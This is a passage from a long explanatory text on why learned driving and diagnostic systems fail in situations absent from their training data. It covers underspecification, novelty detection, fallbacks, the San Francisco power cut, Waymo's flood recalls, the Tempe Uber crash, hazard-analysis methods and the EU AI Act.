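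*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. In the paper's experiments, the predictions of networks of various sizes became nearly linear almost as soon as the input left the training range. The networks therefore failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions that they had fitted well inside that range.

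Braking distance is a quadratic function of speed. Suppose a network learns to predict it for a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second, using data from speeds up to 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The true distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/16$, so the car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and each extra metre per second adds about 2.5 metres at that point. A network that continues in a straight line from there predicts 75 metres at 40 metres per second, but the car needs 100 metres.

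An engineer who knows the physics can give the network the square of the speed as an input. Distance is then a straight-line function of that input, and a ReLU network can extend it correctly. Xu and colleagues explain some successes of graph neural networks in the same way. These networks process objects and the links between them, and can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any they trained on. Extrapolation worked in these cases because the designers used knowledge about the task that the training records did not supply to build the right kind of nonlinearity into the network or its inputs.

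A network can learn even a straight-line relationship incorrectly if its training data do not vary in enough directions. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant throughout training, the networks' errors outside the training range were much larger. In the braking example, water depth is constant at zero in all 1,000,000 records, so the records do not determine how the model should respond when the depth rises. Missing combinations cause a similar problem. If a model is trained on photographs that show camels only in deserts, it may not learn whether to respond to the camel or the desert.

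These results come from small networks with a few clean inputs. A driving network receives millions of pixel values and may never represent water depth as a single quantity, so the straight-line result does not predict what it would do in a flood. The result does show that a network can fit a curve closely without finding the rule behind it.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

When the records do not determine what a model does in a new situation, its behavior can depend on something as trivial as the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reported this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They use "underspecification" to mean that the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data.

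The researchers, most of them at Google, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the copies classified an average of 75.9 percent of images correctly, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

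A model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye gave a similar result. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of photographs from the new camera (287 against 3,712) did not explain this. The researchers also compared two of the copies in detail and found that their probabilities matched the true frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar types of camera, but that the two behaved quite differently for the new type.

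Underspecification is a different fault from learning a misleading cue. If the records support a misleading cue, such as the chest drains in the pneumothorax model, every copy should make much the same mistake. Underspecified copies make different mistakes because the records are consistent with more than one answer. The same training procedure, run with different seeds, could therefore produce both of the braking models imagined earlier, the one that stops before a flooded underpass and the one that drives in.

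D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which run a model on inputs designed to show a particular behaviour. Their results suggest that engineers can often choose a better-behaved model without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

### What broad pretraining can supply

The best defence of observed data is that a model can learn from more than its own task's records. Developers now often start with a model already trained on an enormous collection of images or text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further on their own data. News photographs and home videos contain plenty of flooded roads, so a braking system that starts from such a model may recognise one even if its driving records contain no floods. Those pictures are recordings of real things, so they still count as observed data. On this view, the engineers' mistake was to look only at driving data.

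D'Amour and colleagues' experiment gives this defence some support. Besides ResNet-50, they tested BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table shows the average percentage of images each model got right. The four altered tests use the strongest level of damage, and ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | BiT, with broad pretraining |
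|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 55.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 46.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 52.0 |

BiT gained about 10 points on ordinary images and between 26 and 42 points on every kind of unusual image except those with changed brightness. It was also the larger network, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, it got half of the motion-blurred images right, while the smaller network got a tenth of them right.

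It still got about half of them wrong, and pretraining did not remove the differences between copies. The 30 copies of BiT started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the last stage of training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 points on ordinary images but 1.9 points on images with changed contrast, so whether a copy kept the useful part of its pretraining depended partly on chance.

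Udandarao and colleagues' counts of concepts in web data suggest that such a model often isn't handling something new, because accuracy on a concept rose with the number of examples in the pretraining data. This supports the claim, made in defence of observed data, that broad pretraining supplies recordings that the task's own data lack. But the original weakness returns at a larger scale, because some things are common on the web and others are rare or missing. In Carbone's terms, a model can be reliable only within the combined reach of its data and the knowledge built into it, and pretraining extends that reach without removing the limit.

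Driving probably lies closer to that edge than the number of web pictures suggests. People photograph floods in daylight, from a safe place, with the water in the middle of the picture, whereas a car's camera approaching the underpass at night records a dark surface with reflections. General models also did poorly in Embacher and colleagues' image search, which makes it hard to assume that such models cover rare road scenes.

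The system must also brake when it recognises water. If the driving records contain no floods, that response has to come from something more general, such as a tendency to stop for any unusual surface. The system may or may not have learned this tendency, and looking through 300 million images won't settle the question. The engineers have to test the system in a flood or a good imitation of one. Broad pretraining reduces how many unseen cases go wrong, perhaps by a lot, but the engineers still have to name the cases they want to check.

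### Telling that a situation is new

A system would not need good answers in new situations if it could detect that they were new. It would need a novelty score, which rises as an input becomes less like the training data, and a threshold above which it stops relying on the model.

The easiest score to compute is the model's own lack of confidence. A classifier with a reject option answers only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise hands over to a backup such as a conventional controller or a person. This works reasonably well where the training examples of two classes overlap, because training on similar inputs with different right answers lowers the model's confidence there. But nothing in training lowers its confidence where there are no examples.

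Gu and Easwaran trained a classifier to detect when a small wall-following robot was turning sharply to the right, using readings from two distance sensors. The training data covered only a small part of the possible readings. The classifier was almost always right on that data, but its accuracy fell to 66 percent on test readings from elsewhere, and its confidence remained very high far from any training example. Rejecting predictions with low confidence would therefore have let most of the errors through.

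Their own method scores inputs by where the training data lie, not by the classifier's confidence. It builds a decision tree that separates the real examples from hypothetical points spread evenly over all possible inputs, which represent empty space. The tree divides the space into boxes. A box with few real examples for its size gets a low score, and the system rejects any input that falls inside it. In tests, models made more errors on average in the boxes with lower scores. Engineers can also read off the limits of each box, such as a range of speeds and distances, and collect data there. The method suits systems with a modest number of measured quantities. A camera image has far too many values, so a novelty score for images usually has to work on a short numerical summary that a network computes.

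Another option is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, two copies of BiT disagreed on 6.4 percent of ordinary images and 25.3 percent of ObjectNet images. But each copy got about 48 percent of the ObjectNet images wrong. Since they disagreed on only 25.3 percent, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 22.7 percent, and a detector based on disagreement would miss all of those errors.

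Whatever score the detector uses, someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm, and the choice is hard because new situations are rare. In the earlier example, a fleet that makes 10 million decisions a day meets about 400 situations a day of a kind absent from its records. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of them and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary situations. Each day it catches 380 new situations and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 260 is real. Suppose engineers then raise the threshold so that only 1 in 10,000 ordinary situations triggers an alarm, but the detector catches only half of the new ones. False alarms fall to about 1,000 a day, but the detector misses 200 new situations a day instead of 20.

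The right threshold depends on what an alarm does. If it only saves a recording for engineers to look at later, 100,000 false alarms may be tolerable, but 1,000 may be too many if each one makes the car stop in traffic. A low threshold therefore makes sense for recording and a higher one for stopping.

Engineers also can't measure the miss rate properly, because any situation they collect for a test is no longer new. A detector that catches 95 percent of test cases may catch a much smaller share of unforeseen ones.

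### When the system lacks the feature that marks the danger

A novelty score can only respond to differences that the system represents in some way. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, regard this as a fundamental difficulty for machine learning. They write that if a training set has too few people in yellow clothing, a system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

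Koopman and Widen's other example is the yellow tape that emergency crews put across a street. A car's sensors may detect the tape, and the system may correctly classify it as a thin strip of plastic that can't damage the car. But the system hasn't learned that the tape means "keep out", so it detects nothing unusual, raises no alarm and drives on. They cite a case in which a robotaxi dragged such tape down the street together with fallen power lines.

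A novelty detector that uses a model's internal features can fail for the same reason as the model. Networks tend to discard differences that did not affect their training labels, so a network whose labels never depended on puddles may represent a deep flood and a wet road almost identically. The detector then gives the flood a low novelty score when it should give a high one. A detector that works on the raw image avoids this problem, but it also reacts to harmless changes such as a new billboard.

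A separate source of information, such as a weather warning, a map of low-lying roads or a water-depth sensor, can help, but only if the engineers have thought of floods.

### Fallbacks and the hazards they create

When a system detects that it cannot reliably handle a situation, it needs a fallback, which is the only protection left in unforeseen cases. A diagnostic system can pass the scan to a radiologist. A car can slow down, pull over, stop where it is or ask a person for help. Another risk of carrying on is that one wrong action may put the car in a position even further from its training data.

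A car that stops can still endanger people by getting in their way, even though it hits nobody. Koopman and Widen consider cars that immobilise themselves one of the main safety problems of robotaxis. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by August 2023, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. None of these cases was definitively shown to have hurt anyone. The danger was that they delayed emergency crews, and a car that estimates only its own risk of a crash leaves out the risk from that delay.

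After a collision, pulling over can do more harm than staying stopped. In 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then lost track of her and moved to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Moving out of traffic after a collision is a sensible fallback in most cases. Here it did harm because the system interpreted the situation incorrectly, and a fallback is most likely to start in situations that the system interprets incorrectly.

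The definition of a safe fallback is also unsettled. SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this concept needs a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to act as the fallback, rather than level 4, where the car must perform the fallback itself.

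Koopman and Widen would rather set firm limits on fallback behaviour than ask designers to analyse every effect on the rest of the city. For instance, a car should leave the travel lane whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. It should also avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. People can write such rules before the first incident, when there are no recordings of one.

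### The San Francisco power cut

Fallbacks that work individually can still fail together. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and other cars had to swerve around those that stopped in the middle.

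*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the day, attributes the delays to a backlog of requests for remote confirmation. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car may sometimes request confirmation of its choice from a remote assistant. The power cut produced a surge of these requests, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo says that it introduced the requests as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

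Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a company has 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars get an answer almost at once. If a power cut doubles the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one in line will wait 15 minutes.

Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco held up emergency crews as well as traffic. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and that people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. According to a summary of a later public hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for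 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a report on the mayor's text messages that day, says he told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

Waymo has an interest in showing that its cars could drive, and its account omits how many requests the cars made and how long they waited. Before the company gave that account, Smith considered other possible causes. Mobile networks might have failed along with the power, or the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions. He also suspected that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some stopped taxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free the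 cars in a particular order. Waymo's explanation best fits an overloaded queue, but it does not rule out the other causes.

If Waymo's account is right, the cars' threshold for requesting help suited ordinary days but was badly wrong for the day of the power cut. Most of the requests were in effect false alarms, since the cars were designed to handle dark signals and usually did so correctly. On an ordinary day, such alarms come at scattered times and each takes a few seconds, but a power cut triggers them all at once. The usual assumption that examples are independent then fails. No number of recordings of single cars would have revealed the problem, because a queue of cars waiting for help forms only when a whole fleet is on the road.

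Smith calls the conditions during the power cut "unusual – but still foreseeable", and Koopman and Widen had asked more than a year earlier what would happen if a natural disaster cut off communications or traffic signals. A 2023 incident prompted their question: a line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco, apparently because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network. Although individual dark signals were familiar, a city-wide power cut with thousands of driverless trips under way was a foreseeable case that had not yet been seen.

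Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some checks the company once thought necessary, so it is an improvement only if the cars can now handle dark junctions well enough without them. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup for remote operations. Koopman says that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports.

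### Turning surprises into training data

When a car gets a high novelty score, asks for help or falls back, it can save the recording so that the company can learn from the new situation. Engineers then work out what happened, search the logs for similar cases, label them and add some to the training data and some to the tests. After retraining, they check the new version on old situations as well as the new one before releasing it to the fleet. Machine learning researchers call the general idea active learning. Carbone describes it as sampling new data where the model's uncertainty is high, so that the region in which the model is reliable gradually grows.

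This loop is the natural answer to unseen cases for someone who wants to keep to observed data, and a good fallback makes it much stronger. In Koopman's example of the car with 100,000 types of surprise, learning each type from the road meant one unsafe surprise per type. If the car detects a new situation and stops safely, the first encounter causes only a delay. But the car still needs the same number of encounters, and rare types take just as long to appear.

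The loop also needs a trigger. If a car drives through yellow tape without raising an alarm, it saves no recording. Near misses can expose situations that the system wrongly treated as ordinary, so a sudden hard brake or a pedestrian passing very close is a reason to save a recording even if the novelty score stayed low. Near misses are also far more common than crashes, as the Michigan group's simulations showed.

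As Koopman and Widen describe it, the safety standard UL 4600 requires a company to track safety performance indicators after release and use what it finds in the field to reduce risks it had missed. They contrast this with ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, which allows for later improvement but presumes that the company has already reduced the risk to a reasonable level at release. If dangerous situations have a heavy tail, some of that risk will remain at release.

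Cars can't record every near miss, because some happen to other people. In the cases that San Francisco's fire department counted, the robotaxi often had no collision and may have recorded only a long wait, but the firefighters knew it had delayed them. Reports from emergency crews, bus drivers and pedestrians therefore cover incidents that a company's own logs miss. Smith asks Waymo to publish more in return, including what happened, what it does not yet know, and when it has made each change.

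As with stopped school buses, Waymo's first repair for real floods failed. In the spring of 2026 the company shut down its service in San Antonio, and on 8 May it issued a recall because its cars could drive into standing water. It sent a software patch to all 3,791 vehicles. Less than two weeks later an empty robotaxi got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta during severe storms, The Next Web reports. A patch may change a rule instead of the training data, so this does not show that training on more recordings of floods would have failed. But Waymo had the recordings, knew about the hazard and had strong reason to fix it, and a car still got stuck. On 21 May the company took its cars off the road in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston as well as San Antonio, a measure that did not depend on the cars recognising water.

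## Listing foreseeable situations before they occur

Engineers can tell from weather records, street maps and ordinary experience that underpasses flood, even without a recording of a flooded one. Using that knowledge to make a braking system safer takes several steps, and engineers can overlook a hazard at any of them.

### From the operational domain to the data

Suppose the makers of the braking system define its operational domain as city roads with speed limits up to 40 miles an hour, at any time of day and in any weather except snow. Those roads include underpasses and that weather includes heavy rain, so flooded underpasses are inside the domain even if no car has recorded one. The engineers then divide the domain into scenarios, including one in which the car approaches an underpass with standing water across its lane.

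The two main hazards in this scenario are that the car may drive into deep water and lose control or stall, or that it may brake hard at a shallow puddle and be hit from behind. The required behaviour has to address both, for example by requiring the car to stop before water deeper than 15 centimetres and continue slowly through anything shallower. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels about 18 metres a second. If it takes one second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second on the wet road, it needs about 58 metres to stop, so it has to recognise deep water from about 60 metres away.

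That distance determines what data the engineers need. A ten-metre stretch of water that starts 60 metres away spans about a fifth of a degree vertically when seen by a camera 1.5 metres above level ground. If the camera has 1,000 rows of pixels covering 30 degrees, the water fills about seven rows. News photographs taken from the edge of a flood would therefore be little help. The engineers need images taken from 60 metres away and further, by day and by night, labelled with the measured depth. They also need images of puddles and wet roads from the same distances, so that the system learns to distinguish them from floods.

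The required behaviour needs as much care as the detection. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, according to the flood recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The filing gives no cause. The car may have misjudged the depth, or its software may have had no firm rule to stop, but in either case a requirement to detect water would not have been enough.

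Waymo responded the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It went back to the first step and made the operational domain smaller, which needs no training data. A full remedy was still in development in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

### Searching with guide words and control actions

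Safety engineers use systematic methods to find hazards, so that they don't rely on what comes to mind in a meeting. One of the oldest is HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s. A team combines each function of a design with each of a fixed set of guide words, and asks how the function could deviate and what would follow. The table applies five guide words to one function of the braking system, which is to report water on the road ahead and its depth.

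| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system reports no water, because the dark surface looks like wet tarmac | The car drives in at full speed |
| More | It overestimates the depth of a puddle | The car brakes hard and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Less | It underestimates the depth of a flood | The car slows down but drives in |
| Late | It reports the flood from only 20 metres away | The car cannot stop in time |
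| Other than | It reports the reflection of a lorry as a real lorry | The car stops, then drives in when the reflection disappears |

People rarely think of a case like the reflection without a prompt. Each row also suggests data to collect, such as pictures of still water that reflects nearby vehicles.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a passenger drowning. They then draw the control structure. In the underpass example, planning software controls the brakes, cameras send data back to it, a remote assistant can approve a route, and an operations team can close roads on the map.

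Next, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. The software might not command a stop when the water is deep. It might command one too late, or on a dry road with traffic close behind. It might cancel the command too soon, for instance after a high lorry ahead has driven through the water. For each of these, the analysts look for causes anywhere in the structure. For example, a remote assistant might tell a stopped car to continue because a camera image doesn't show how deep the water is.

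STPA is good at finding hazards in which a component works but the system still fails. In the Waymo flood incident, the car detected the water but responded wrongly. A HAZOP limited to the detection function could have missed this, although one that also covered the planning software would probably have found it. ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Adee, Gansch and colleagues write in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) that it recommends methods such as STPA when engineers don't understand well enough how a system interacts with its surroundings. They add that, to their knowledge, STPA cannot quantify those interactions, so it doesn't show which hazards matter most.

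### Inputs from faults and attacks

Floods and reflections are part of the normal environment, but a system also receives inputs that come from its own faults or from hostile people. Ashmore and colleagues divide a model's possible inputs into four overlapping spaces:

- The *input space* contains everything the software can accept. For a camera system, this includes any grid of pixel values, even random noise.
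- The *operational space* contains the inputs to expect in intended use. A flooded underpass is one, and so is a view with a fly on the lens.
- The *failure space* contains inputs that result from failures elsewhere in the system. A cracked lens puts an image here, as would a leaking seal that fogs the camera in heavy rain.
- The *adversarial space* contains inputs from an attacker, who might lay a reflective sheet on a dry road to make cars stop.

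Each of the last three spaces needs its own search. For the operational space, engineers can work from the operational domain, as above. For the failure space, they examine the system's architecture to find which faults could affect the model's input. Some faults never reach the model, because the system can withhold images from a camera that has failed its self-test. Collecting real examples of the others is often costly or unsafe, so Ashmore and colleagues expect engineers to create most of them artificially. For the adversarial space, engineers can try known kinds of attack, but this misses kinds nobody has invented yet.

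### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry underpass | A flooded underpass, once somebody has listed it |
| Unknown | A scene that nobody thought of and the car handles well | A scene that nobody thought of and the car handles badly |

People can know about a situation that has never been recorded, such as the flooded underpass. The pneumothorax patients without chest drains were in the data, but no one knew their effect on the model until a radiologist looked at its errors.

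Once engineers list a hazardous scenario, it moves from the lower row (unknown) to the upper row (known), and they then have to change the system so that the scenario is no longer hazardous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for scenarios that remain unknown, the standard requires engineers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable and to keep monitoring after release.

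Abrecht and colleagues, at the car parts maker Bosch, also describe the chain of events that the standard assumes. A triggering condition, such as the flood, exposes a weakness in the network, which never trained on similar water. The network then wrongly outputs "dry road", and the car behaves hazardously by driving in. A wrong output need not lead to hazardous behavior. In their example, a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires the car to stop for another sign that also requires stopping, so no harm follows.

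Recordings can help extend a list of triggering conditions. Adee and colleagues, also at Bosch, asked experts what could make a perception system miss an object when it uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The experts' first list included objects partly outside the field of view, reflections, and objects hidden behind others. The researchers fitted a probability model based on this list to about 20,000 labelled instances, most from European highways, and flagged the scenes whose results were improbable under the model. The experts searched these scenes for conditions missing from their list, such as dense traffic or cars loaded on a trailer. If adding a new condition to the model reduced the number of flagged scenes, the researchers counted that as evidence for the condition.

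This method uses recorded data to correct what the experts imagined, which partly addresses the concern that a list only reflects what its authors already believe. However, it can only find conditions that occur in the recordings, so it cannot show anyone a flood scene if no flood was recorded.

### From safety requirements to data requirements

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes a University of York method for connecting the results of a hazard analysis to the training data. Engineers start with safety requirements for the whole system and assign some of them to the learned component. They translate these into requirements they can test a model against, then derive data requirements from those. At each stage they record why the new requirements are sufficient. The result contributes to a safety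 case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example with stop signs. They start from how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps judged against a careful human driver. From this, and from the distance the car needs to stop comfortably, they derive a requirement for the object detector: it must find a stop sign in 95 percent of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and the probability of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1 percent in each frame. (At 10 frames a second, 1 percent would mean a false sign about every ten seconds, so the car must not stop on the evidence of a single frame.)

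The next step is to set requirements for the model. Its mean average precision, a combined score for finding, classifying and locating signs, must be at least 0.90 and must stay there as rain, fog, glare and other listed conditions vary. The data must then cover these conditions. The reason for including images in thick fog can therefore be traced to the model's required score, and from there to the hazard of a car failing to stop at a junction.

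Hawkins and colleagues observe that leaving requirements implicit in the data is a particular problem for rare events, because developers still have to show that the system controls the risk. They see the same problem in DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6 percent of the training data came from male patients. They argue that a written requirement should have specified the balance of sexes, because doctors would use the model for women too.

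AMLAS does not guarantee that the training data will include flooded roads. Hawkins and colleagues mention floods under robustness, a model's ability to cope with inputs that are similar to its training data but not the same. For a braking system trained only on dry and wet roads, a flood may not be similar enough, so a robustness requirement helps little unless it leads engineers to include floods in the data. AMLAS also takes the hazard analysis as given, and its safety argument explicitly assumes that the engineers identified the system's safety requirements correctly. If they never thought of floods, they can follow every later stage correctly and still have no data on them.

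### Counting combinations

A list of conditions soon produces more combinations than anyone can record. Suppose the engineers describe the approach to an underpass by eight factors, including water depth, light, rain, speed and traffic behind, and give each factor four values. There are then

$$4^8=65{,}536$$

full combinations. A team that staged 16 a day, every day, would need more than 11 years.

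A common compromise is to cover every pair of values at least once, for example deep water with darkness, and deep water with heavy rain. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 combinations of values, so there are 448 pairs of values to cover. Each scene sets all eight factors and therefore covers 28 of these pairs. Covering all 448 takes at least 16 scenes, and standard algorithms do it with a few dozen at most.

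This leaves out most combinations of three or more conditions. The eight factors produce 3,584 combinations of three values, and 24 scenes can cover at most 1,344 of them, or 37.5 percent. Suppose the braking system fails only when deep water, darkness and high speed occur together. A set of scenes that covers all pairs will include deep water in the dark, deep water at high speed, and darkness at high speed, but it may not include a scene with all three. Engineers can add combinations that the hazard analysis shows to be dangerous, which requires fewer scenes than covering every combination of three.

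Covering pairs is also mainly a way of choosing tests. One scene per pair is far too little for training, as the 100 recordings of people with bicycles showed. The count depends on how the engineers divide each factor into values. "Deep water" is one value, but it includes clear water, muddy water and water with a floating car in it.

A count of combinations covers only the factors that someone has listed. Paterson and colleagues' table for stop signs lists six: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. With three or four values each, these give 1,728 full combinations and 183 pairs of values. The table omits falling snow. The researchers present the six factors only as a possible set and call for a justification that they are sufficient. An omission like this is much easier to notice in a six-line table than in a million images.

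Abrecht and colleagues argue that listing has to stop somewhere, because nobody can specify every texture, colour and reflection in a street scene. They recommend using the operational domain to plan where and when to collect data, since real recordings will also capture the details nobody specified. They prefer this to using a test track or synthetic data. This is a good argument for real data, because a team with floods on its list can wait for heavy rain and drive to low-lying roads, and its recordings will include litter, ripples and headlights that it would never have thought to add.

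### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The case closely resembles the invented example of a person with a bicycle, except that this road had street lights. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

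The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The system then repeatedly changed its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane like ordinary traffic. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

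The system then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. By the end of that second, a collision was unavoidable. The system was not designed to brake as hard as it could when that would only make the impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

The system's treatment of pedestrians was part of the problem. It predicted movement partly from the goal it assigned to each type of road user, such as continuing along a lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The system could still use such a person's speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier NTSB report as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report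 is more exact, because the speed-based prediction did partly provide for them.

The situation was almost certainly foreseeable. Uber tested the cars day and night on urban roads at up to 45 miles an hour. Arizona has a law on where pedestrians may cross, which implies that some cross elsewhere. The partial provision also suggests that someone at Uber had thought of such crossings. The NTSB found that the company did not adequately manage the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. In a HAZOP, combining "the pedestrian uses a crosswalk" with "other than" would have identified the case immediately.

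A correct prediction would probably have saved her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

The crash also had other causes. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber's inadequate risk assessment was a contributing factor. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

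The Uber crash shows that a company can foresee a situation and still fail to work out what its system must do in it. It does not show that the system had too little training data. More recordings of people with bicycles might have made classification steadier, but they would not have changed the rules that discarded the pedestrian's earlier movement and delayed the braking. Uber later changed both the tracking and the emergency braking.

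Guidance written after the crash can contain the same gap. Hawkins and colleagues' guidance includes a requirement, meant only as an illustration, that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or close to it. A team that wrote no other requirement for pedestrians would not have covered Herzberg, who was not at a crossing.

### What practitioners report

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people about how they specify training data for critical systems. Eight worked in companies, mostly on vehicles or telecommunications, and two were academics with industry experience.

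Six of the ten said they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be, or criteria for when a data set was complete. One described an instruction to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Even a requirement that images contain a road left people unsure what kind of road. Some of them selected data by habits that had developed over time and that nobody had properly documented.

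The researchers also found that the operational domain could depend on the data available, whereas safety engineers recommend defining the domain first and then collecting data to cover it. If a company leaves floods out of its domain because it has no recordings of them, its data will look complete even though the roads will still flood.

Five interviewees said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. ISO has since addressed AI in road vehicles in ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. The study cannot show how common these problems are, because it relied on ten interviews and company contacts helped choose the participants. But vague requirements could plausibly explain why a well-known hazard never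 gets into the data set.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires parts of this work for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 9, providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use a system as intended, and assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. An example could be a hospital using a diagnostic model intended for adults on children.

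Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, including its geography. Providers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

"Representative" and "complete" can conflict for rare dangers. If 3 in every million decisions involve floods, a proportional sample of a million records is representative but contains only about three floods, too few to learn from. The wording allows a provider to add more, since the data must also be complete. But a provider has to know what situations a purpose involves to judge whether its data is complete for that purpose, so one that looks only at its recordings will find it hard to comply.

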